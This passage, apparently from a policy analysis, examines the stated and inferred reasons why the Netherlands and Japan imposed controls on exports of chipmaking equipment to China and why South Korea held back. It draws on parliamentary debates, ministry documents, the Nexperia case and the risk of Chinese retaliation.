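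In September 2024, Klever extended the licence requirement to older immersion machines, which her predecessor had not restricted. She said she had acted "for reasons of security", because technological advances had increased the risks (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). In her note to the new rules, she wrote that these machines could also help to make chips for advanced military applications (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2024).

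The argument was plausible. Schreinemacher had told MPs in December 2022 that machines once thought fit only for ordinary chips could make advanced ones when combined with other technology, and SMIC had since made advanced chips this way. But Klever did not cite SMIC or any other example.

The reference to weapons of mass destruction disappeared in 2024 and did not return. In the January 2025 note to the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025), Klever referred to "undesirable (military) end use". This wording is slightly broader, since the brackets allow for an end use that is undesirable but not military. These differences are weak evidence of a change in reasoning, because both notes are short and amend a regulation whose original reasons still applied. Dutch ministers kept giving roughly the same military reasons while Washington's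 reasons shifted.

### What the intelligence services have published

In her December 2022 letter, Schreinemacher wrote that officials judge a sale using open and confidential sources. These include reports by the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD), and a public assessment of threats from other states published three days before the letter.

The two intelligence services' public reports on Chinese efforts to obtain technology gave ministers support for both the economic-security and the military rationale. In its annual report for 2022, the AIVD called China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security. The MIVD put more weight on the military danger, reporting in April 2024 that Chinese spies had targeted the Dutch semiconductor, aerospace and maritime industries to strengthen China's armed forces.

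These reports make it credible that Beijing wants Dutch chip technology for its army as well as its economy. They are weaker support for requiring export licences for the machines, because licences do not stop hackers or dishonest employees from stealing the technology. The case for controlling the machines depends on where the chips they make end up, and ministers referred MPs to confidential briefings on that question.

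### Nexperia and the fear of shortages

In 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the chipmaker Nexperia for reasons that had little to do with weapons. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, basic chips in enormous numbers, many of them for cars. On 30 September Vincent Karremans, the minister of economic affairs, invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act to gain the power to block major company decisions. He cited serious failings in Nexperia's management. He feared that know-how and production capacity would leave Europe and that the company's chips might be unavailable in an emergency.

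China responded on 4 October by stopping Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Most of the company's chips pass through China for packaging, so European carmakers soon warned of shortages. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after Beijing began letting shipments resume.

Karremans acted almost entirely on economic-security grounds. He used a different law from the one behind the machine controls, and the harm he feared was a shortage. In a letter on the chip sector from the 2023–24 parliamentary session, published on Officiële bekendmakingen, the cabinet had already warned that the Netherlands and Europe relied largely on Asia for chip production and were therefore vulnerable to disruption. China's export ban then caused the kind of disruption that Schreinemacher had aimed to prevent by avoiding dependence.

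American policy still played a part. Washington put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and the affiliates rule it announced on 29 September 2025, the day before Karremans's order, extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Dutch court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch government in June that the company would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive in October. Karremans denied acting under American pressure. The case therefore makes it fairly easy to distinguish economic security from military security as a motive, but not to distinguish the Dutch government's own reasons from American influence.

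### Doubts in parliament

Marieke Koekkoek, an MP for the pro-European party Volt, suspected that the Dutch government was taking its security argument from Washington. In a debate on 21 December 2022, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), she said that most military equipment uses older chips that China can already make, while AI and cloud computing need EUV machines, which were already controlled. She could not see what restricting immersion machines would add. She also said that, as she understood it, the United States itself had insisted in 2014 on removing DUV machines from the Wassenaar list. In her view, American decisions now also had economic motives, which did not necessarily favour Europe.

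Part of this has held up poorly, since Huawei has since produced AI chips in China without EUV machines. Her point about older chips has held up better. In the same debate, MPs raised reports that ordinary Dutch chips had turned up in Iranian drones used against Ukraine. Schreinemacher called the reports terrible, but said that such chips also go into microwaves and toasted-sandwich makers, and that controlling them would shut down almost all chip exports. The government therefore restricted machines because of what their chips might do, but did not restrict chips that were reportedly already being used in a war. This is defensible, because the Netherlands has far more leverage over the machines and can restrict them with less harm to exports, but it means that military harm alone does not decide what the Dutch control.

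Schreinemacher answered the charge of borrowing by saying that the Netherlands made its own assessment. She accepted that security and economic interests sometimes coincide, but said that security came first. Koekkoek also wanted the Netherlands to negotiate as part of a European coalition. The government's position, which the Tweede Kamer had published earlier that session, was that export control is a national power and the Commission has no authority to act. Both replies are about who decides, and they do little to show that the decision was right.

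Laurens Dassen, Volt's leader, questioned the security rationale in September 2024. He wrote that Chinese factories needed advanced American etching tools to make advanced chips on ASML's older machines, and that American companies had been free to sell those tools until October 2022. He asked why Washington had allowed those sales if security was the reason for stopping Dutch EUV exports years earlier, and whether American officials had promised anything in return for the new Dutch controls. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024), Klever refused to discuss talks with other governments and repeated that each country makes its own assessment.

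Dassen also worried that denying China the machines would push it to develop its own and deprive Europe of one of its few sources of leverage. Klever noted his view and added only that a licence requirement is not an export ban.

She gave similar answers on the same day to two left-wing MPs, who had asked which further restrictions Washington wanted and whether American companies stood to gain from them. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen (beiden GroenLinks-PvdA)* (2024), she described the controls as national decisions based on national security. When another MP asked how the government would keep ASML from becoming a pawn in America's economic struggle with China, the government again said that it made its own decisions, according to the Tweede Kamer. It added that a stronger European chip industry would make the country more resilient. This last point is an economic-security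 argument, and it would apply to pressure from Washington as well as from Beijing.

Secrecy was the other main complaint. In November 2022 Hammelburg objected to having to learn of the policy, in vague terms, from a newspaper interview with the minister. Schreinemacher's letter of 1 December included a confidential annex that only MPs could read, and officials briefed them privately a week later. When newspapers reported a deal with Washington that month, Hammelburg and Sjoerdsma asked what risks the Netherlands would have run without it. Ministers replied on 20 December that no change of policy was then at issue, and referred them to the three aims and the private briefing. By the end of January the Netherlands had reached its understanding with the United States and Japan.

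MPs therefore knew more than the public. Koekkoek, who had attended the confidential briefings and told Schreinemacher that she did not feel uninformed, still wanted the government to consider whether the policy served Dutch security or American economic interests.

The government publishes a monthly list of the export licences it grants. The television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) asked the foreign ministry whether it had approved dual-use exports to China only for civilian use. The ministry replied that the list was complete, including licences for China, and that officials assess every application individually. Outsiders can see from the list what the government allowed, but they cannot check the reasoning behind a decision.

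After reports in June 2026 that the United States had accused ASML of selling EUV technology to China, MPs asked how the cabinet would respond. The foreign ministry answered that the Dutch authorities would make their own decisions on enforcement, based on Dutch law, objective facts and their own assessment of the risk.

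## The Japanese government's stated reasons

Japan's trade ministry, METI, said it was controlling chipmaking machines to keep advanced chips out of military use. This reason was narrower than the Dutch government's, because the Dutch trade minister had also mentioned dependence and technological leadership in her letters to parliament. The Japanese cabinet had written similar economic aims into a national strategy, but METI left them out when it explained the controls.

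On 14 February 2023, about two weeks after Japan reached its understanding with the United States and the Netherlands, a reporter asked Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the trade minister, about the controls. The reporter pointed out that China accounted for 33% of sales of Japanese chipmaking machines, blamed the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement for crushing a strong Japanese industry, and asked whether joining another American strategy would harm the country. According to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), Nishimura replied that Japan had made no decision on new restrictions and added only that "maintaining international peace and security" required strict export controls.

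Most of Nishimura's answer was about rebuilding Japan's chip industry. He said Japan's share of the chip market had fallen from 50% to about 10%, partly because earlier governments had held back large subsidies because of American objections. The government had now set aside 1.3 trillion yen for chips and was backing Rapidus, a company founded to make the most advanced ones, in cooperation with the United States and Europe. Japan's need for these partners gives it an economic reason to stay close to Washington on export controls, though Nishimura did not make that connection.

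On 31 March he announced that exporters would need licences for 23 types of equipment. According to METI's transcript, he warned that military use of advanced chips could endanger international peace and security. He also cited recent changes in other countries' controls and the need to complement the Wassenaar Arrangement. He said Japan was highly competitive in this field and wanted to fulfil its responsibilities "as a technology owner country". Dutch ministers made almost the same argument about their own country's extra duty.

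METI's official overview of the ministerial order of 23 May, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), gives the same reasons for the order. It does not name a weapon, a military user or a country. Japan's 1949 foreign trade law lets METI require a licence for exports that would hinder international peace and security. Nishimura's favourite phrase came from this law, so it reveals about as little about motive as the Dutch references to public security. Two years later, METI's slides on further additions, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), again described Japan as a responsible holder of technology that wanted to prevent military diversion.

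### Checking for military use

Nishimura stressed that the measure was not a ban. Officials would check each application for a risk of military use, and if they found none, the export could go ahead.

CISTEC, a Japanese centre that helps companies comply with export controls, doubted that exporters could supply the evidence. *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (CISTEC, 2023) points out that a chipmaking machine does not itself go into a weapon, so any military use depends on where the chips go. The most important military uses of advanced chips are in command, communications and surveillance systems, which a foreign supplier can hardly see. Chinese law also requires companies to get official approval before sending abroad any information about end uses and users.

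CISTEC suspected that the United States had imposed its near-ban because of the same difficulty, which BIS had raised in 2022. CISTEC asked METI to use information from allied governments when judging applications, so that companies would not have to investigate their own customers.

Chinese trade bodies disputed the military argument. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade said that the machines could not be put to military use and that their chips generally went into consumer electronics, according to Huanqiu's *中国贸促会、中国机电商会、中国半导体行业协会发表声明*. The point about the machines is fair, but Nishimura's argument was about the chips. The chips may well generally go into consumer electronics, but some could still reach the Chinese army.

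METI's *中間報告* (2024), an interim report by an advisory subcommittee published that April, argued that the post-Cold War export control system was designed to stop terrorists and states without an arms industry of their own. But a state with a strong industrial base can develop ordinary or immature technology for military use, even if nobody could foresee that use at the time of sale. The report's example was Russia's war in Ukraine, but the description also fits China.

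The subcommittee wanted controls to concentrate on the riskiest transactions, although this argument, taken to its conclusion, could justify refusing almost any sale to a Chinese factory. It proposed extra checks on long-term risk only for transfers of know-how, reasoning that a government cannot take knowledge back, whereas it can stop later shipments of goods.

### A rule for every country, with easier terms for 42

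Reporters asked Nishimura on 31 March whether he had China in mind. He replied that the rule covered exports to all regions and that "we do not have any particular country in mind". He repeated this at a press conference on 4 April, after China had protested (METI transcript, 2023).

He was technically right that the rule covers every destination. But Japanese exporters can often get a bulk licence, which covers many shipments at once, and the type available depends on the destination. METI gave easier terms to 42 countries and regions. According to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), these are the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. China is among the roughly 160 countries left out.

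The Tokyo law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune describes the export licence terms in *日本の新たな半導体輸出規制改正の概要とその影響* (Nakagawa and Zhang [中川 and 張], 2023) and *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023). A "general" licence covers approved combinations of goods and destinations. A "special general" licence can cover more destinations, but the exporter must run a compliance programme. A "specific" licence covers only repeated sales to one established customer. An exporter who cannot get any of these must apply for each shipment.

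| Destination | Bulk licences for machines, and for know-how on using them | Bulk licences for know-how on designing and making them |
|---|---|---|
| United States and other "whitelist" countries | General or special general | Specific |
| South Korea | Special general | Specific |
| Other partners | Special general | Specific |
| China and others outside the partner list | Specific | Specific |
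| North Korea and similar cases | None | None |

Officials seem to have chosen the partner list to protect the chip supply chain among friendly economies. The list includes Taiwan and Singapore, which are important in that chain but do not belong to Wassenaar, and CISTEC praised METI for keeping the chain open. China is by far the largest buyer of chipmaking machines outside the list, so the rule mainly affects China, although it formally applies to some 160 countries.

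One part of the design supports Nishimura, however. Know-how for designing and making the machines qualifies for only the narrowest bulk licence, even when it is going to the United States. A measure aimed purely at China would not need that restriction. METI may routinely handle such transfers this way, but the effect is to protect Japanese toolmakers' knowledge from American as well as Chinese competitors.

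Few observers believed the rule had no target. Jiji Press (2023) mentioned exports to China in its headline, *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭*, and reported that Japan had aligned itself with the United States. The Chinese industry body CCCME, in its *Solemn Statement from China Chamber of Commerce for Import and Export*, accused Japan of breaking the World Trade Organization's most-favoured-nation principle, which requires members to treat each other's trade equally. For Japan, as for the Netherlands, the risk of such complaints was a reason not to name China.

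Diplomacy was probably another reason. Nishimura made his announcement the day before Yoshimasa Hayashi, the foreign minister, left for China on the first visit by a Japanese foreign minister in more than three years, according to the Taipei Times. On 2 April Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, asked Hayashi not to join the American restrictions on advanced goods such as AI chips. Hayashi gave the same answer as Nishimura.

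CISTEC supported the controls but wanted METI to explain which changes in the "increasingly severe" security environment made the rule necessary. CISTEC believed the rule was meant to deter states that were using advanced weapons to challenge the existing order. It noted that the Dutch government, which also avoided naming China, had at least referred to geopolitics and national security.

METI has since been franker about the general trend in export controls. In *安全保障貿易管理を巡る最近の動向* (METI, 2024), slides from December 2024, it divided the history of export controls into three periods. In the current one, which it called great-power competition, governments try to stop advanced technology from leaking to "specific countries". The slide describes governments in general and does not mention the May 2023 order, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Japan's own controls were not aimed at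 any particular country.

### Self-reliance and indispensability

Japan had its own economic security policy before the United States announced its controls in October 2022. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an economic security strategy in late 2020, according to The Jakarta Post's *Japan's obsession with economic security* (2023), and parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022.

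The act has four parts. It supports supply chains for critical goods, funds research on important technologies, lets officials screen equipment for key infrastructure in advance, and keeps sensitive patents secret. By April 2024 the government had designated 12 critical goods, including chips, and METI had about 910 billion yen for supply chains in one supplementary budget. The act does not regulate machine exports, which still fall under the 1949 law.

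It also never defined economic security, as the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Japan integrated economic security into its new National Security Strategy* points out. In December 2022, the cabinet defined it in the Government of Japan's *National Security Strategy of Japan* (2022) as ensuring national interests such as peace, security and prosperity "by carrying out economic measures". This definition is so broad that World Policy Conference's *Understanding Japan’s Approach to Economic Security* asks whether the term is about economics or security.

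The strategy is clearer about its aims. It says Japan should become more self-reliant, including by curbing "excessive dependence on specific countries", and keep its technologies advanced and "indispensable" to other countries. Its measures include stronger export controls. This is the document that connects the controls with economic security, and the cabinet approved it about six weeks before the understanding with Washington.

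Japan's aim of self-reliance resembles the Dutch aim of avoiding dependence, but its aim of indispensability is more distinctive. In its December 2024 slides, METI presents chipmaking machines as a field in which Japan has a technological advantage and recommends keeping sensitive technology from leaking. Indispensability differs from Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead because a country can be indispensable in a few machines and materials without leading in chips or AI overall.

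Even if Japan is indispensable, it still has to decide whether to sell the machines to China. In 2023, Hideki Yasuda, an analyst at Toyo Securities, predicted that the controls would eventually force China to develop its own machines, the Taipei Times reported. Dassen later raised the same worry in the Netherlands. Case-by-case licensing suits a government that wants to restrict sales to Chinese customers without losing those customers.

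### What the texts say about AI

METI's overview of the 2023 order does not mention AI, and neither did Nishimura when he discussed the controls at the three press conferences. The strategy's chapter on economic security does not mention it either, although a passage on intelligence proposes using AI to analyse information. Lawyers and journalists in Japan did link the controls to AI at the time. Nakagawa and Zhang explained that the machines were essential for making chips for supercomputers and AI.

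The 2024 interim report lists AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and space among the emerging technologies that will matter for security. A footnote explains that the American controls were meant to hold back China's computing capacity, and it summarizes Sullivan's view that leadership in key technologies is essential for security. The subcommittee reported this as American policy without adopting it. It described how technology changes warfare by writing about drones, satellite communications and 3D printers in Ukraine.

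METI's December 2024 slides come closer to the technological-lead rationale. They describe fierce competition between the United States and China in chips, quantum technology and AI, and they call for Japan to secure an advantage in computing. But they also present the contest as a danger to Japan, because it could split technology into rival blocs and cut supply chains.

AGI does not appear in the order's overview, the press conferences or the slides, and the interim report's analysis of threats contains no equivalent idea. The closest phrase in the report is "game changer" technologies, which it recommended that officials watch. The phrase most likely refers to changes on the battlefield, since the report's examples are precision-guided weapons and better military command systems, though someone who expected a decisive race to AGI would certainly include AGI under that heading.

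### Taiwan and China's measures since November 2025

Japan's military argument focuses more on threats near its own territory than the Dutch one does. The 2022 strategy noted that China had not ruled out using force against Taiwan and had fired ballistic missiles into waters around Japan. It called China's conduct "the greatest strategic challenge" to the country's peace and security.

In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. That possibility makes the case for controls more concrete, because Japanese forces might then face weapons containing chips made on Japanese machines. METI did not mention Taiwan in its published reasons, all of which predate the remark.

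Beijing was angry and has since imposed several economic measures on Japan:

- **Dual-use exports:** China has restricted exports to Japanese firms of items with possible military uses.
- **Listed organizations:** In June 2026 it put 20 Japanese organizations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist, citing national security, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*.
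- **A chipmaking chemical:** Since 8 September 2026 Chinese importers have had to pay deposits of up to 99.2% on Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that chipmakers use to deposit thin films. The affected exporters include Shin-Etsu Chemical.

Officially, the deposits are a provisional measure against dumping, meaning exports at unfairly low prices. But *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports of key chipmaking* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, includes the investigation among China's measures against Japan. Japan's government protested and promised to respond appropriately. Chinese chipmakers may suffer too, because Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade they need.

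Nakagawa and Zhang had warned of something similar in April 2023. They thought China might respond to the machine controls "in an entirely different context", for instance by restricting materials that Japanese industry needs or by limiting Japanese companies' business in China. A government that retaliates this way does not have to admit why, so nobody outside Beijing can say how much of the pressure since 2025 is about Taiwan and how much, if any, is about the machine controls.

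Chinese pressure strengthens Tokyo's case for self-reliance, since the 2022 strategy had already accused China of exploiting other countries' dependence on it. The effect on machine exports is less clear. Japanese toolmakers have relied heavily on Chinese customers, and Beijing has shown it is willing to act against Japanese suppliers to the chip industry. Any further control now carries a greater risk of retaliation than it did in 2023, when Nishimura said that companies expected only a limited effect.

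### Conviction or deference to Washington

Jun Osawa, a researcher at the Nakasone Peace Institute in Tokyo, believes that Japan changed its policy out of conviction. His *How Japan Defines Economic Security* argues that China's rise as a military threat and an economic rival made the government rethink its whole approach to national security. He says the shift began in 2014, sped up in 2017 and led to the act and the strategy of 2022. CISTEC took a similar view in *日米輸出管理協力に関する意見* (2023), writing that Japan and the United States had based their new security strategies on a shared understanding of the problem.

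The best evidence for this view is a METI advisory report of June 2021, sixteen months before the US rules. It recommended that small groups of countries with the relevant technology control exports together, because the existing agreements were too slow. Japan was therefore looking for an alternative to the Wassenaar Arrangement before the United States asked for one. But the report also advised caution about national measures, which fits badly with Nishimura's claim that Japan was simply doing what it considered necessary.

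The evidence that Japan was deferring to Washington is mostly about timing. Nakagawa and Zhang called it extremely unusual for Japan to control goods that no international agreement covered, and they traced the decision to an American request. CISTEC also saw the American rules of October 2022 as the trigger. It wrote that Washington appeared to be using the foreign direct product rule to pressure allies into following, and that Japan and the Netherlands then had to spend energy denying that they were following. It added that the machines served chip technology that was already five or six years old, and that companies had been selling them around the world without licences. A government acting purely on its own concerns could have restricted them earlier.

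The two explanations fit together fairly well. Japan was already worried about China for its own reasons, which helps explain why the government agreed so quickly. Washington largely determined when Japan acted and which industry it dealt with first. METI chose the form of the controls, preferring a published list of machines and case-by-case licences to the American near-ban.

Companies had a practical reason to want the governments aligned. When METI proposed further additions in 2024, it assured companies that competition would be fair because several countries had already taken similar steps, according to CISTEC's *「貨物等省令」の一部改正案等に対する意見募集について（速報）改訂版* (2024). The American rule was a heavier burden because Japanese exporters had to pay American lawyers to find out whether it applied to their products, even when it did not. In its 2023 comment, CISTEC asked the Japanese government to seek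 an exemption for allies that adopted similar controls, and in December 2024 the United States exempted Japan from its expanded rule on chipmaking machines.

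## South Korea's reasons for holding back

South Korea adopted no equivalent of the Dutch and Japanese rules in 2023, although it relies on American troops for protection against nuclear-armed North Korea. Its president from 2022 to 2025, Yoon Suk Yeol, was also keen to strengthen the alliance. The main reason for holding back was probably that Samsung and SK Hynix owned factories in China that needed American equipment, and the US government let them have it even though South Korea had no such controls. Fear of Chinese retaliation and a preoccupation with North Korea were further reasons.

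South Korea's motives are harder to document than the Dutch or Japanese ones because a government has to explain a new rule but seldom explains why it has not adopted one. The best evidence is what Seoul did restrict, what it asked Washington for, and what its ministries said when the factories were at risk.

### What Seoul can restrict, and what it does

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires exporters to get a permit for "strategic items" on a list kept by the trade ministry. The list generally follows the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar agreements, and the ministry often cites them as the reason for changes, according to Chambers' legal guide *Sanctions 2025* (2025). Wassenaar did not cover most of the machines that Washington restricted in October 2022, so following it left those machines uncontrolled in South Korea.

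In January 2024 parliament amended the act to let the ministry also list items on the basis of "multilateral export control cooperation" equivalent to the older agreements, according to Asia Economy's *'Jeollyakmuljam Gwalliwon → Muyeok Anbo Gwalliwon' Change*. The change suits a government that prefers to follow others, since it can now act once a group of partners has done so, without waiting for Russia to agree.

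The law may therefore explain some of the delay in 2023, but it explains little after that. CSIS concluded in its survey of allies' legal powers that South Korea could restrict exports of items not covered by the international agreements, as well as exports to named foreign buyers. No ally, including South Korea, had publicly restricted Chinese chip or AI firms by name.

Seoul has used its wider powers gradually. In December 2024 the ministry proposed export controls on 21 more items, including quantum computers, very-low-temperature cooling systems and 3D printers. It said many countries already controlled such goods to protect international peace and national security, according to Asia Economy's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers*. The controls took effect on 28 February 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea*.

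By mid-2026 the list also had four entries for chipmaking equipment, and in July the ministry proposed expanding them. BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the additions:

- **Lithography:** machines that the existing Wassenaar-based entry does not cover. South Korea has no rival to ASML, so this would probably matter most for sales of used machines.
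- **Deposition:** eight kinds of equipment, including machines that build up films one atomic layer at a time and machines that fill tiny gaps with tungsten or cobalt.
- **Crystal growth:** machines that grow layers of silicon or silicon-germanium on a wafer.
- **EUV pellicles:** the thin membranes that keep dust off photomasks in EUV machines.

The ministry expected the changes to take effect on 1 September 2026. They would bring South Korea's control list much closer to the Dutch and Japanese lists, about three years after those countries expanded theirs. The ministry said the changes were meant to keep up with international agreements and similar cooperation. Their effect on China would depend on how officials judged each application.

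South Korea has been far tougher on Russia than on China. Its "catch-all" controls require permission to export goods that are not strategic items but might have a military use. The number of items that need such permission for Russia has risen from 57 to 1,402 since 2022, according to the law firm Hwawoo. The government's guide to classifying exports, *자가판정 시스템 이용 매뉴얼* (2026), applies this screening to five "countries of concern", which BKL names as Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus.

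Seoul is willing to impose long lists of controls on a major power when its allies do the same, so its restraint towards China needs an explanation specific to China.

### The factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian

Samsung's factory in Xi'an makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off. SK Hynix makes DRAM, a computer's fast working memory, in Wuxi, and NAND in Dalian. According to widely reported estimates from 2023, Xi'an produced about 40% of Samsung's NAND and Wuxi about 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM. Neither company could quickly replace that much capacity elsewhere.

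The American rules of October 2022 covered equipment for making DRAM at 18 nanometres or below and NAND with 128 or more layers, so they threatened to cut off Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China from American machines and parts. Washington gave the two companies and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC a one-year exemption. In December 2022 a Korean industry official expected this treatment to continue and did not expect Japan or the Netherlands to be stricter than the United States, according to Kim, in *Japan and the Netherlands Align Steps on Semiconductor Sanctions Against China*.

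Seoul had a reason to avoid antagonizing Washington, which could refuse to renew the exemption. But the exemption already gave the companies what they needed, so Seoul had much less reason to adopt controls of its own. Those controls might even have led China to retaliate against the same factories.

### From standing permission to annual approval

In October 2023 the US government replaced the temporary exemption with validated end-user status. Under this system, created in 2007, it approves a factory in advance and specifies what the factory may receive. Suppliers can then ship those items without applying for a licence each time, and the permission does not expire. Yoon's office announced the decision on 9 October, and his senior economic secretary, Choi Sang-mok, said it had resolved the chip companies' most important trade problem.

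That reaction is good evidence of Seoul's priorities. Seoul had secured equipment for the factories without adopting matching controls. By making the permission permanent, Washington gave up one of the strongest inducements it could have offered in exchange for such controls. Washington could still withdraw the permission, but the companies could plan as if it would last.

The status lasted a little over two years. On 29 August 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would end on 31 December. The department called the status a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, because no American-owned chip factory in China had it. Commerce said it would license equipment to keep the affected factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. It expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year.

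The disadvantage to American companies was a commercial complaint. The limit on upgrades fits better with the older concern about advanced chip production in China, although in 2022 Washington had treated foreign owners more leniently than Chinese ones. South Korea's trade ministry said it had stressed to Washington that the global supply chain depended heavily on the factories running stably, and it promised further talks to limit the damage.

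The two governments avoided an immediate crisis. In January 2026 the South Korean foreign ministry's Center for Economic Security and Foreign Affairs reported that Washington had approved the year's equipment shipments as a block (*경제안보 Review*, 2026). The companies therefore did not have to apply separately for each shipment, but they would need a new American decision each year.

The need for annual approval gives Seoul a recurring reason to cooperate, because a dispute with Washington could interrupt supplies to the factories. But Seoul has also learned that Washington can withdraw a supposedly lasting exemption for reasons unrelated to South Korea's conduct, so a promise of favourable treatment in return for new controls is less persuasive than it was in 2023.

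Over time, the limit on upgrades may weaken South Korea's case for holding back. Memory makers have to keep adopting new processes to cut costs, so factories that cannot modernize will gradually lose value, which would leave South Korea with less to protect. Both companies are trying to prevent this and want to invest in modernizing their Chinese plants, according to Nam (2026), in *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map*.

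The limit has become awkward for both countries. SK Hynix, for example, hoped to help pay for a possible $45 billion investment in New York by producing more at Dalian, which required installing American machines there. The US Commerce Department was reluctant to approve the machines because they might increase the plant's capacity or improve its technology. James Jungbok Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is burdening the companies whose investment it wants. The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times has used the dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

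Seoul would also be involved if a South Korean chipmaker left China. In October 2026 the government announced that it would widen its reviews of "national core technologies" to cover companies selling or withdrawing from overseas subsidiaries, according to *국가핵심기술 심사대상 해외법인 매각·철수, 외국인 M&A 확대* (주, 2026). If Samsung or SK Hynix decided to sell one of its factories in China, officials would probably want to make sure the factory's technology did not go to a Chinese competitor.

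### Dependence on China as a customer and supplier

South Korea's economy depends heavily on chips. In August 2026, chips made up $46.65 billion of its $98.25 billion in exports (안, 2026, *8월 반도체 수출만 467억달러…'역대 최대'*). Mainland China bought roughly 40% of South Korea's chip exports in 2022.

The Dutch and Japanese governments worried about losing sales of machines, but South Korea is more concerned about its sales of memory chips to China. Equipment controls would not stop those sales, and might even help them by making it harder for Chinese firms to make their own memory. South Korea's dependence on Chinese customers therefore discourages controls mainly because Beijing might punish Korean companies in response.

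South Korea also needs Chinese materials. On 1 December 2026, ETNews reported in *중 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* that Chinese export restrictions on germanium, gallium and yttrium were disrupting the supply of materials, parts and machines for chipmaking. Korean makers of laser equipment were short of germanium parts and had fallen behind in production. Seoul's caution had not protected its industry from these restrictions, but South Korea's dependence on Chinese materials does give Beijing an easy way to apply more pressure.

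### What South Korea learned from THAAD

South Korea had already suffered heavily for a decision that strengthened its alliance with the United States. In July 2016 it agreed to host THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles. The two allies said they needed it to defend against North Korea, but China objected that the system's radar could reach deep into Chinese territory.

Beijing never officially admitted to retaliating. Korean pop concerts and television dramas disappeared from China, and in March 2017 travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea. Chinese authorities, usually citing fire safety, closed most of the supermarkets in China run by Lotte, which had provided land for the missile site. The number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell from about 8 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. The Hyundai Research Institute estimated the economic loss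 for 2017 at around 8.5 trillion won, or 0.5% of GDP.

The dispute eased in October 2017, after South Korea's foreign minister told parliament that the government was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile-defence network, and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. The existing THAAD battery stayed in place. Later governments learned that Beijing could punish Korean businesses over a security decision, deny doing so, and then demand further assurances.

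The comparison has limits. China left Korean memory chips alone in 2017 because its electronics factories needed them. It still needs them, though it now has larger memory makers of its own. The trade ministry has not cited THAAD in explaining its export controls, but it is reasonable to infer that THAAD influenced them, because Samsung and SK Hynix have far more at stake in China than Lotte did.

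Recent cases have kept the danger of Chinese retaliation current. In October 2025 China imposed sanctions on five American subsidiaries of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, accusing them of helping a US trade investigation, but suspended the measures a month later. In January 2026 it restricted dual-use exports to Japan. *2026년 중국의 대일본 이중용도 품목 수출통제 조치의 함의와 시사점* (류, 2026) discusses the restrictions as economic coercion and notes that Beijing borrowed from American-style secondary boycotts, which punish third parties for dealing with the target.

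After Washington sanctioned a Chinese refiner over Iranian oil in April 2026, Beijing used its 2021 blocking rules for the first time, barring companies and banks in China from obeying the sanctions. The law firm Shin & Kim warned Korean companies about their exposure in *미국의 헝리 제재와 중국 대형은행 세컨더리 제재 가능성* (2026). If Beijing applied the same rules to export controls, a Korean-owned factory in China might have to choose between breaking Chinese law and losing its American equipment.

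### North Korea comes first

South Korea's security planning gave priority to the threat from North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, which was not an obvious reason for controls on China. In December 2022, the same month that Japan's security strategy singled out China, Yoon's government published an Indo-Pacific strategy that described China as a "key partner" for prosperity and peace in the region.

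China accounts for well over 90% of North Korea's trade and can veto new United Nations sanctions, so South Korean presidents have tried to keep its cooperation on North Korea. A dispute over chipmaking equipment could make this harder while doing little to reduce the threat from Pyongyang. Dutch and Japanese ministers had no comparable reason to keep Beijing's goodwill.

South Korea also depends on American protection against North Korea, which gave it a reason to join the controls. If fear of losing that protection had been decisive, Seoul should have been among the first to join. Washington's willingness to exempt the Korean factories suggests that it did not make equipment controls a test of loyalty.

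South Korea had less military reason than Japan to join the US controls. Japan regarded China as its main military challenge and adopted controls, while South Korea was more worried about North Korea and held back. But Samsung and SK Hynix also had chip factories in China that were more exposed than any Japanese ones, so comparing the two countries cannot show how much of the difference was due to military concerns and how much to commercial ones.

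### The Yoon and Lee governments

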